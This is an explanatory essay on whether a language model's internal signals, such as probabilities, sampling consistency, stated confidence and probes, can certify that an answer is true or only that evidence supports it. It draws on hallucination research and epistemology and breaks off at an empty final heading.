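# Can a language model's internal signals certify that an answer is true, or only that evidence supports it?

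## What internal signals are, and what it means to certify an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by generating one word or part of a word at a time, and a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. Researchers call such fluent errors hallucinations. Because the wording is a poor guide to these errors, many researchers have looked for signs of them inside the program.

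An internal signal is any quantity computed from a model's weights (the fixed numbers that training leaves behind), its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input) or its output probabilities, as well as the confidence it states on request. Such a signal might be used to certify that an answer is true or that evidence supports it. An answer is true, or factually correct, if what it says agrees with how the world is. A stated body of evidence supports an answer when it entails everything the answer says. Karpowicz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that no internal signal can certify truth in the worst case, while a checker that has the evidence can certify support. How much this rules out depends on what the signals are and how strictly "certify" is defined.

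### From a prompt to an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token of the prompt with a list of numbers, then runs these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each list separately. The list that a layer computes for a token is called the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. At the end, the model converts the last token's hidden state into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

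Karpowicz works through a toy model with a vocabulary of six tokens (a blank, "The", "quick", "brown", "fox" and "dog"), a single layer, and hidden states of five numbers. The prompt is "The quick brown". The hidden state for "brown" starts as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Two attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step with different weights, each put half their attention on "brown" and a quarter on each earlier word. The first head links "brown" to "fox" with strength 3, so it adds half of that, 1.5, to the position for "fox". The second links "brown" to "dog" with strength 1.2, so it adds 0.6 to the position for "dog". After small feed-forward adjustments, the hidden state is −0.03, 0.21, 1.13, 1.31, 0.52. Softmax then gives "fox" a probability of 31.6%, "brown" 26.5% and "dog" 14.5%.

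The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the computation until it generates a token that marks the end. Because of the random draws, the same question can produce different answers. The link between "brown" and "fox" came from the weights, and no step of the computation checked it against anything outside the model. A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights, without a document in its prompt.

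### Four families of signal

The easiest signal to obtain is the probability the model gave to each token in its answer, which it computes anyway while generating the text. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the probability of the whole sequence as the most straightforward measure of confidence. A three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36. Longer answers score lower regardless of content because their sequence probability is a product of more factors below one, so *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which is 0.71 in this example.

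Entropy is a related measure that uses the probabilities of all the candidate tokens. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over those probabilities p, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. In the toy model it is 2.38 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six equally likely tokens, so the probabilities were fairly even when the model produced "fox".

Both quantities concern strings of tokens, which is a weakness. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* that a sequence probability expresses confidence in how the model words a claim rather than in the claim itself. If a fact has five equally natural phrasings, the model has to divide the probability among them. One way around this is to show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the single token "True".

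The second family relies on asking the model the same question several times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes three attempts to get the same date from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. All three outputs, "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", were wrong, although the prompt asked for an answer only if known. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten score 0.7.

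Counting exact matches works for dates and multiple-choice letters but not for sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers, put two in the same cluster when each entails the other, and compute entropy over the clusters. If seven samples mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy calculated from these counts is 1.16 bits. If all ten mean Paris but are worded differently, the semantic entropy is zero, while the entropy over distinct strings is 3.32 bits.

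A language model also does the clustering, and it compares the meanings of answers without checking whether they are true. In one case, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering mistakenly separated the two, which made the answer look uncertain when it probably was not. More importantly, the method targets errors that vary between samples. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it in ten out of ten samples, with a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not guarantee factuality.

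Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, prompt models for a score between 0 and 100, in one version before there is an answer and in another after showing the model the answer. The model generates this score as it generates any other text, so the score need not match the model's underlying probabilities. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that models tend to give high, rounded scores, a tendency that training on human preferences may reinforce.

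The fourth family reads the model's hidden states instead of its output, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recover a property such as whether a statement is true or false. Probes need the most access, because reading hidden states usually requires having the model's weights. Token probabilities are available only where the provider exposes them. Stated confidence and repeated sampling require only the model's text, so they work on closed commercial systems, though ten samples cost about ten times as much as one.

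### How researchers build a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) describe a full procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They start with 1,594 labelled statements, half true and half false, from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). The statements follow the pattern "The city of Paris is in France". They feed each statement to the model and record the hidden state of its last token, the full stop, at a chosen layer, because attention lets that token gather information from the entire sentence. This gives a list of 4,096 numbers for each statement, paired with the statement's label.

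Next they set aside 478 statements and fit a linear classifier to the other 1,116. After subtracting the average hidden state, the classifier multiplies each number in the list h by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Training adjusts the weights w over 1,000 steps so that the probe's output is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. If hidden states had only two numbers, weights of 1 and 0.5 would turn the hidden state (2, −1) into a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. The weights w form an arrow in the space of hidden states, known in the literature as a truth direction. The researchers then test the trained probe on the 478 statements not used in training. They repeat the whole process at every layer.

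Marks and Tegmark also find the arrow by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones, which requires no iterative fitting. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types of probe. Two linear probes had the highest accuracy and a small neural network did worse, so extra complexity does not obviously help.

A probe's good test score might come from the wording of the statements rather than the model's processing. One way to check is to train a second classifier that sees only the words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this and found that such a classifier scores close to chance on most true/false datasets, which rules out wording as the explanation on those datasets. But the probe may still be detecting a property of the hidden states other than truth, since many other properties could separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia".

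The probe just described classifies statements that someone else wrote. For detecting hallucinations, it is better to classify the model's own answers, which takes a slightly different method. Liu and colleagues had models answer trivia questions, marked each answer right or wrong against a reference, and trained classifiers on hidden states from the first token of the answer. Published scores come from both designs, and the two kinds of score measure different things.

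In either case the labels come from outside the model, from someone who already knew where Paris is. After training, the probe computes its score from the hidden state alone, so the score is an internal signal, but the probe's direction and cut-off still depend on outside knowledge from the training set. Even methods without a trained classifier tend to need some outside knowledge. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) gathers the hidden states of a whole text, counts the directions along which they are nearly as strong as along the leading one, and takes a high count as a sign of hallucination. The count needs no labels, but the threshold for "high" comes from validation data.

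### Ranking and calibration

Researchers grade these signals mostly by two standards. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.0.

Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct answer with a wrong one. The exception is 0.6 against 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

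A signal is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it assigns 80% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If 600 answers have 90% confidence and 80% of them are correct, while another 400 have 60% confidence and 60% are correct, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

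A signal can be well calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and attaches "70%" to every answer. Lin and colleagues observe that such constant scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help identify the wrong answers. The AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, if every correct answer scores 0.02 and every wrong one scores 0.01, the scores rank the answers perfectly but are badly calibrated.

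Even an informative, perfectly calibrated signal assigns high confidence to some wrong answers. If it assigns 95% confidence to 10,000 answers, about 500 of them will be wrong, as calibration implies. Because all 10,000 have the same score, the score can't be used to identify the wrong ones.

### Certifying and predicting

A signal predicts correctness if it does better than chance on average, even if it is sometimes wrong. Certifying correctness is much stricter, because every answer the rule passes within its intended scope must be correct.

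The five answers above show how easy it is to mistake one for the other. A cut-off at 0.75 passes the answers scoring 0.9 and 0.8 and stops both wrong ones. But whoever chose 0.75 had seen the labels, and a sixth answer could score 0.95 and be wrong. Similarly, a probe's AUROC of 1.0 on 478 held-out statements describes only its performance on those statements. A single wrong answer above the cut-off refutes a claimed certificate. Establishing one requires either checking every case in its scope or giving an argument that covers them all.

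Whether a signal is a valid certificate depends on which questions it covers. If a model happens to answer every question about national capitals correctly, then "pass everything" is a valid certificate for those questions. But showing that the model makes no errors there requires a list of capitals, and anyone with the list can check the answers directly and ignore the signal.

A rule can also meet the demand for zero errors by rejecting every answer, but such a rule is useless. Learning theorists encountered this problem long ago. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) describes Rivest and Sloan's "reliable and probably useful" learning framework, in which a learning program may respond "I don't know" but may never give a wrong label. Because a program that always abstained would satisfy that condition, the framework also requires that, with high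 probability, the program abstain on no more than a small fraction of cases. The share it does label is its coverage. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) similarly requires an algorithm to abstain wherever it might err and still predict correctly on a nontrivial number of examples.

A certificate of truth therefore has to pass some answers and never pass a false one. The second requirement makes certification much harder than prediction. A filter that passes 4,000 answers, three of them wrong, would be an excellent predictor, but it would not certify any of those answers. A weaker guarantee limits how often errors get through, say to 5% of the answers passed, and it depends on a sample of answers that someone has already checked.

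## Truth and support are different relations

A certificate must specify whether it guarantees that an answer is true or that the evidence supports it. Many answers meet only one of these standards, so a rule that never passes a false answer may still pass an unsupported one.

### Defining the two relations

Karpowicz defines K(r) as the set of claims that an answer r makes, and T(q) as the set of claims that are true and relevant to a question q. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer "The capital is Canberra", both sets contain only the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

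He measures an answer's distance from the truth with a cost:

J(r, q) = ν(K(r) △ T(q))

The triangle stands for the symmetric difference, the claims that belong to one set but not to both. The function ν gives a weight to any set of claims. If every claim weighs 1, the difference has weight 0 for "Canberra" and weight 2 for "Sydney", which makes one false claim and omits one true claim. If the question also asks for the currency, the difference for "The capital is Canberra" has weight 1 because the answer omits the currency, although nothing in it is false. The weight is therefore zero only if the answer is complete, whereas an answer is true if all its claims agree with the world.

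In practice, nobody has T(q) itself. Karpowicz describes it as the best available approximation, a set of claims that an outside party has labelled true. In an experiment, this set is the researchers' answer key, and if the key is wrong, a correct answer gets a positive cost.

Support requires a body of evidence E and a list of permitted reasoning steps. Karpowicz starts with the claims in E, adds everything the permitted steps yield, and keeps applying the steps to the enlarged set. All the claims collected this way form the closure of E, written E*. Suppose E contains "Sydney has more people than Brisbane" and "Brisbane has more people than Perth", and the only permitted step is to chain comparisons. The first round adds "Sydney has more people than Perth". The next adds nothing, so the closure has three claims. Karpowicz limits the resources each step can use but not the number of steps,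 so a claim at the end of a long derivation belongs to the closure as fully as a claim copied from a document.

The evidence supports an answer when every claim in the answer belongs to the closure, or K(r) ⊆ E*. Karpowicz calls such an answer "grounded". The definition does not use T(q), and he also requires whoever selects the evidence to do so without consulting T(q). Whether a program can check that an answer is grounded depends on the closure.

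His main application adds the content of the question to the authorised documents. Taken literally, this makes any false presupposition in the question part of the evidence. If someone asks why Australia moved its capital to Sydney, an answer that says the capital moved there counts as supported.

### The four combinations

An answer can be true or false, and supported or unsupported. All four combinations turn up with a single question if the evidence varies:

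| Evidence | "The capital is Canberra" (true) | "The capital is Sydney" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| A page on the federal parliament that names Canberra as the capital | Supported | Unsupported |
| Documents on population and the largest cities | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A brochure that wrongly names Sydney as the capital | Unsupported | Supported |

An answer's truth is the same in every row of its column, but its support changes with the documents, even though the answer and the facts about Australia stay the same.

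The middle row is Karpowicz's example of an answer that is true but unsupported. The retrieved documents contain nothing about Australia's government, and the model answers "Canberra" from its parametric memory. A checker that tests K(r) ⊆ E* rejects this correct answer. Karpowicz defends the rejection by arguing that a model that goes beyond the evidence in this way would give an equally unsupported false answer wherever its memory was wrong.

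In his mirror case, one document contains the false claim that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. Applying "every altitude" to the summit of Everest puts "Water boils at 100°C at the summit of Everest" into the closure. An answer that repeats this is supported but false, because water boils there at about 70°C. The checker is correct to pass it, since it tests only whether the answer stays within the evidence.

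Adding a better document does not fix this, because Karpowicz assumes that reasoning is monotone, meaning that new premises never remove old conclusions. If a second document gives the correct boiling point, the closure contains both values and the checker passes either one. If the permitted steps include all of classical logic, and the evidence also includes the fact that water has only one boiling point at a given pressure, then the evidence contradicts itself and entails every claim. Karpowicz acknowledges that new premises can overturn old conclusions in some systems of reasoning, and that these systems would need a more complicated definition.

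Part (iv) of his Theorem 11 proves the general point, that support and zero cost are logically independent. The proof constructs one answer for each mismatch:

- Take a claim a that is in the closure but not in T(q). An answer consisting only of a is supported, and its cost is at least the weight of a, which is positive.
- Take a true claim b that is outside the closure, and a question for which b is the whole truth. An answer consisting only of b costs zero, because K(r) and T(q) are identical, but it is unsupported.

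So neither relation implies the other. The argument does not depend on J's completeness requirement, since a is simply false and b is true.

Truth and support are correlated even though they are logically independent. Answers that a good encyclopedia supports are true far more often than answers it does not support. Also, not every body of evidence produces both mismatches. If all the statements in E are true and every permitted step preserves truth, then everything in the closure is true, so support guarantees truth. But nobody can learn from the answer and the evidence alone that this guarantee holds, because someone must also establish that the evidence is true, which depends on facts about the world.

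### Faithfulness to a source

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) drew a similar distinction for automatic summarisation some years earlier. It treats a summary as faithful if the source document supports everything in it, and counts paraphrases and inferences from the document as supported. Faithfulness is therefore support with the document as E, although human readers decide what follows from the document.

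"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" divides unfaithful material into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent information in the document, while extrinsic ones add information that isn't there. One example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary called his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentions Khan and the office, but not that he had held it. The journalist's own summary dated the election to 2016. That year was correct but did not appear in the article, so it counts as an extrinsic hallucination even though it is true.

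To find out how common each kind was, the researchers had three annotators examine summaries that four models and the original journalists had written for 500 BBC articles. For the most faithful model, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. The journalists' summaries contained unsupported material in 76.9% of cases, more than that model's 73.1%, even though the researchers presumed them to be factual. This is because the dataset's makers used each article's introductory sentence as its summary and separated it from the rest, and journalists often put facts in that sentence that they don't repeat later. The models are too old for their error rates to matter now, but the journalists' figure shows that good human writing can contain many true claims that the source text doesn't support.

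However, the annotators checked truth only for summaries they had found unfaithful, and the final tally counts every faithful summary as acceptable. If a BBC article contained an error and a model repeated it accurately, the annotators would have missed it. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a summary is faithful but false, as in Karpowicz's boiling-water case.

Maynez and colleagues also tried checking summaries automatically, with a classifier that estimates whether the document entails the summary. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings of faithfulness but only 0.26 with ratings of factuality, roughly as expected for a tool built to detect entailment. They also warn that a system can game such a check by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails, whether or not it makes a useful summary.

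### Attribution to a source

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) use the judgement of an ordinary reader or listener where Karpowicz uses a formal closure. A system supplies a sentence s and source passages P, and s is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

Before applying the test, an annotator has to fill in the context a sentence depends on, so that it makes sense on its own. In one of their examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "he was 25 years old". The annotator reads this as the claim that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. Subtracting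 the dates gives 25, so the answer passes.

Because the test is worded "According to P", it does not check whether a statement is true. A reader can agree that, according to a document, water boils at 100°C on Everest without believing that it does. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality. They treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to be measured separately.

Attribution and Karpowicz's support can still differ, because a human hearer brings knowledge that is in neither the passage nor the list of permitted steps. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a sentence that puts the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy at 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer also needs to know that the trilogy consists of those three films. Most people would accept the sentence anyway,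 but under Karpowicz's definition it is unsupported unless someone has added the missing fact to E. Anyone who builds a support checker has to decide how much common knowledge to allow, and a strict checker will reject many answers that readers consider well sourced.

### Whether the answer came from the evidence

Support and attribution both compare a finished answer with a source, and neither depends on how the model arrived at the answer. Part (i) of Karpowicz's theorem makes this explicit, since K(r) and E* alone determine the verdict.

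Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" from memory, and a search tool then finds a government page that names Canberra as the capital and attaches it as a citation. Attribution holds because the page states the answer, and support holds because the page is evidence for it, even though the page played no part in producing the answer.

The model's answer and citation look the same whether it relies on the page or on its memory. One way to tell would be to replace "Canberra" with "Perth" on the page before the model answers. The answer will change if the model relies on the page, but not if it relies on its memory.

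Drawing on a document does not guarantee that the document supports the answer either. The summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor took the name and the office from the article but combined them wrongly.

A citation added afterwards is still useful because the reader can open the page and check the claim, but it is weak evidence about the model's other answers. Someone who sees ten well-cited answers may conclude that the model bases its answers on its documents, when it may only have learned those ten topics well in training.

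### Hallucination relative to a reference world

Researchers disagree about what counts as a "hallucination" because they check answers against different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

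One proposal is that every evaluation should first name a reference world model, which is the source, database or set of real-world facts used to judge the answer, and a conflict policy for cases where sources disagree. Each claim in the answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

Liu and colleagues' definition captures truth relative to a chosen reference. It picks out factual errors when the reference is real-world facts, and contradictions of a document when the reference is that document. It does not capture support, because claims whose truth is unknown relative to the reference do not count as hallucinations. In one example, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and gives it a population of two million. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as having no real capital,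 so the claim about the capital is false, but the truth of the population claim is unknown. Under Karpowicz's definition, both claims are unsupported. Likewise, the answer "Canberra" is unknown relative to documents about population, so it is not a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition but is unsupported under Karpowicz's.

The gap narrows if the evaluator declares the reference complete. In the summarisation example, a rule makes the article a complete and authoritative account of the events. If "complete" means that whatever the article leaves out is false, then avoiding hallucination comes close to being supported. That rule would be harsh for most documents, because they leave out nearly all true claims.

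The conflict policy fills a gap in Karpowicz's scheme. When one document gives 100°C for Everest and another gives 70°C, a monotone closure keeps both values, but a policy such as "the physics textbook overrides the brochure" selects one. Someone has to choose the policy, and a bad policy will select the wrong value.

### True, supported and still lucky

Even an answer that is both true and supported, the best of the four combinations, may need further scrutiny. The reason is well known in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justification.

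On a traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes two cases that meet all three conditions without being knowledge. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't realise it. His conclusion is true and justified, but he inferred it from the false belief that Jones would get the job.

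In the other case Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists agree that Gettier refuted the traditional definition.

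His argument uses two premises, and both have counterparts in Karpowicz's framework. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, just as evidence can support a false answer. The second is that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it, much as the closure contains the consequences of its own claims.

Smith's case does not fully match strict support. His evidence is strong, but it does not entail that Jones will get the job, since company presidents can be wrong. Smith's conclusion is in the closure of E if E contains the claim that Jones will get the job, but not if E contains only the claim that the president gave his assurance. Requiring strict support moves the risk of error from the inference to the evidence without reducing it.

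The mistaken document about boiling points also produces a Gettier case. It claims that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, which implies that water boils above 50°C at the summit of Everest. That answer is true and the document supports it, so it would pass both a fact-checker and a support checker. But it is true for reasons unrelated to the document, and the same document will lead to a false answer if someone asks for the exact temperature. A correct, supported answer therefore doesn't prove that the evidence behind it is sound.

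### The deceived thinker

Gettier's cases separate truth and justification from knowledge. Another thought experiment asks how closely justification itself depends on truth.

Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, credits Alvin Goldman with developing the theory in the most detail, beginning with a 1979 paper. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs, as perception and memory do under ordinary conditions. Wishful thinking and guesswork are unreliable. The theory explains why anyone who cares about truth should also care about justification, since reliably formed beliefs are mostly true.

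Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, object to reliabilism with what became known as the new evil demon problem. Suppose that, unknown to us, a demon or a malevolent scientist has made our perception, memory and inference unreliable, but our experiences and reasoning are exactly what they would have been otherwise. Reliabilism implies that our beliefs would then be unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen reject this because we would have pursued the truth just as carefully as anyone else, and they conclude that we would be just as well justified as we are now.

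This verdict fits internalism, the view that justification depends on factors accessible to the thinker's mind. Many internalists are also evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified when the thinker's total evidence supports it, and they often take that evidence to consist of experiences. On that view, a deceived person and an undeceived one with the same experiences have the same evidence and the same justification, even though only the undeceived person's beliefs are true.

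Beddor asks what an experience supports, using the example of appearing to sit in a chair. An ordinary chair would make that appearance very likely, and so would a demon who wanted to fake one. By Bayes' theorem, the appearance raises the probability of both hypotheses. If the appearance is equally likely under each, it leaves their relative odds unchanged. Someone who considered the ordinary chair 1,000 times as probable as the demon beforehand should still do so afterwards. Any preference for the ordinary chair must therefore come from something other than the appearance.

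Lehrer and Cohen also see some reason for the opposite view. They distinguish "personal" justification, which depends on what the thinker actually accepts, from "verific" justification, which must survive the removal of everything false from what the thinker accepts. A deceived person has only personal justification. We can treat documents the same way. If we remove the false claim about boiling points from E, both "100°C on Everest" and the lucky answer "above 50°C" lose their support. This relation is more demanding than support and handles both examples well, but only someone who knows which claims are false can apply it.

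Internalism, the view that justification depends only on what is accessible from within, at first seems the more encouraging theory for a signal inside a language model. If it is right, the prompt, including any documents in it, and the model's hidden states might contain everything a signal needs to register whether an answer is well justified. (This comparison concerns only where the relevant information is, and does not require that models have beliefs or experiences.) The drawback is that such a signal would track how good the answer looks from the inside, so it would be equally high for a model with sound documents and for one with skilfully forged ones.

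On a reliabilist reading, a signal's value alone can't establish that an answer is true or even supported. A score of 0.95 might accompany answers that are nearly always right in one setting and usually wrong in another, and someone has to check the answers against the facts to find out which. Reliabilism does connect justification to truth in a way that internalism doesn't. But most reliabilists set the threshold for reliability below 100%, so a reliably formed belief can still be false, and a reliable signal can predict that an answer is true but not certify it.

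Some reliabilists reply that the demon's victim has beliefs that are blameless but not justified, just as a driver is blameless for doing 61 in a 60 zone when a broken speedometer shows 59. Others judge a process by its reliability in normal conditions, or in the world of whoever is making the judgement, and so count the victim's perception as reliable. On these views, justification depends on the choice of test conditions. Anyone who validates a signal faces the same choice, and a good record on ordinary questions shows little about how the signal will perform on questions designed to mislead the model.

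### Reliability without evidence

The philosopher Laurence BonJour attacked reliabilism from the opposite side, with a case in which a reliably formed belief seems unjustified. As Beddor recounts it, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. One morning he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. BonJour holds that the belief is irrational, however reliable its source. Keith Lehrer later described a man called Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer that gives him thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp believes that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside but has no idea why.

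The model that answers "Canberra" without a relevant document is in a position similar to Norman's. If it reliably recalls capital cities, a reliabilist can call the answer justified. An evidentialist who counts only the retrieved documents as evidence cannot. They therefore disagree about the same answer that Karpowicz uses to separate truth from support. Which judgment is more useful depends on the task, because a quiz player wants a reliable guess, while a lawyer citing a contract wants an answer that is in the contract.

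### Which process counts

A reliabilist also has to say which process produced the belief, which raises the generality problem. Beddor's example is a belief that there is a dog outside the window. The process could be described as vision, vision of a dog, or vision of an animate creature in good light on a Tuesday afternoon. All three descriptions fit, but the types of process they describe may have different success rates.

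The same difficulty arises with a model's answers. Suppose a model gets 70% of all trivia questions right, 98% of questions about capital cities, and 85% of questions about capitals that are not their country's largest city. A question about Australia's capital belongs to all three groups, so the reliability of the model's answer, "Canberra", could be 70%, 98% or 85%. Nothing in the model's activations determines which group is the right one.

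Published scores for internal signals also involve this choice. An AUROC or a calibration error describes how a signal performed across a test set. It therefore measures global reliability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* defines as the reliability of a type of process over all or many of its applications. A different choice of test questions could give the same signal in the same model a different score.

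Narrower groups resemble the case at hand more closely, but they contain fewer answers to check. The narrowest group contains only this model's answer to this question on this one occasion. Its success rate is either 100% or 0%, and nobody can know which without finding out whether the answer is true.

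## The argument that no internal signal can certify truth in every case

A success rate describes a group of answers, but a certificate has to be right about every answer it passes. For ordinary factual questions, a short argument shows that no signal inside a model can meet that standard. It applies to models of any size and probes of any quality, and it has three premises:

1. An internal signal is a function of the model's weights, its input and the random seed.
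2. The truth of a factual answer depends on how the world is.
3. Two possible worlds can share the same weights, input and seed and still differ on whether the answer is true.

Let θ stand for the weights, x for the input and z for the seed. The input includes everything the program receives, such as hidden instructions and the date. Any internal signal then has the form

s = S(θ, x, z)

and the model's answer depends on the same three things. In two worlds that share them, the model gives the same answer with the same signal, so a rule that looks only at the signal must treat the answer the same way in both. If the rule passes the answer, it passes a falsehood in one world. If it stops the answer, it rejects a truth in the other.

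A certificate may reject true answers, but it must never pass a false one. Suppose a model produces the same answer through the same computation in two worlds, and the answer is true in one and false in the other. A certificate that covers both worlds must then reject that answer. A single pair of worlds rules out only that answer, but a certificate can pass fewer answers as such pairs become more common. If every answer the model gives could have come from the same computation in a world where it was false, the certificate must reject them all.

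All the usual signals have this form. Entropy and token probabilities are calculated directly from the model's computation. Sampling ten answers uses ten random seeds, but all ten can be the same in both worlds. A probe also has weights and a cut-off, which researchers set using labels from outside the model. They set them before anyone asked the question, so the probe is the same in both worlds.

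### A death an hour before the question

Suppose a model finished training in January and has no search tool. At 3 pm one day in June, someone asks it who is president of a certain republic. It answers "Elena Marsh", who won the last election, and a probe gives the answer a score of 0.97.

In one world Marsh is at her desk. In the other she died at 2 pm, and under the constitution the vice-president took office at that moment. The prompt is the same in both worlds, down to the date and time, so the model's hidden states are identical. The score is therefore 0.97 in both, although the answer is true only in the first. Moving the cut-off can't separate the two cases. Sampling ten answers can't either, because if all ten are "Elena Marsh" in one world, they will be in the other too.

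Answers about who holds a real office can also go out of date. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. According to RNZ's *Artificial Intelligence not reliable news source, European media study says* (2025), ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all answered "Francis" when broadcasters asked who the Pope was, although Francis had died and Leo XIV had replaced him. The same answer would have been correct in March 2025. Outdated information in a model's weights or on a web page could produce this error, so the error does not show that the weights caused it.

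A model's weights are themselves evidence about the world. If Marsh had lost the election, newspapers would have reported a different winner, and training on those reports would have produced different weights. This is why models can answer factual questions and why internal signals can predict correctness. But this evidence would let an internal signal certify an answer only if it ruled out every world in which the answer is false. It can't do that for a death that happened after training, and it can't always do it for older facts either. If a battle took place on 3 May but every chronicle dates it to 4 May, a model trained on the chronicles could end up with exactly the weights it would have had if the chronicles were right.

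Liu and colleagues judge hallucination against a reference world, and they note that a model's internal representation of its environment can be incomplete or wrong. They also observe that a fixed list of correct answers is inadequate when truth depends on the environment's current state and history.

For other questions, the second world seems too far-fetched to matter. "Canberra" would be the wrong capital only if Australia had moved its government since training, or if practically every atlas were mistaken. Someone could reasonably ignore those worlds, but this narrows the scope of the certificate. A valid certificate may exist within that scope, on the condition that Australia has not moved its capital. The signal is the same whether or not that condition holds, so someone has to check it by other means. Also, even if only one answer in 100,000 is out of date in this way, a service that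 answers 10 million such questions a day gives 100 wrong answers a day.

Search tools change the situation more. If the model looks up the presidency at 3 pm and finds a report of Marsh's death, its input is no longer the same in the two worlds, so its answer and signal can differ too. But other pairs of worlds still share every input. If no news site has reported the death yet, the model retrieves the same page whether Marsh is alive or dead. If a site has reported it, the report may be true in one world and a hoax in the other. Search can still shorten the period in which an answer may be out of date from months to minutes, which is a large practical gain.

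A search tool helps only if the model uses it. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the event and it answered "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google did not. The information was available, so this failure was avoidable, unlike the one in the hour after Marsh's death.

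### The best a signal can offer

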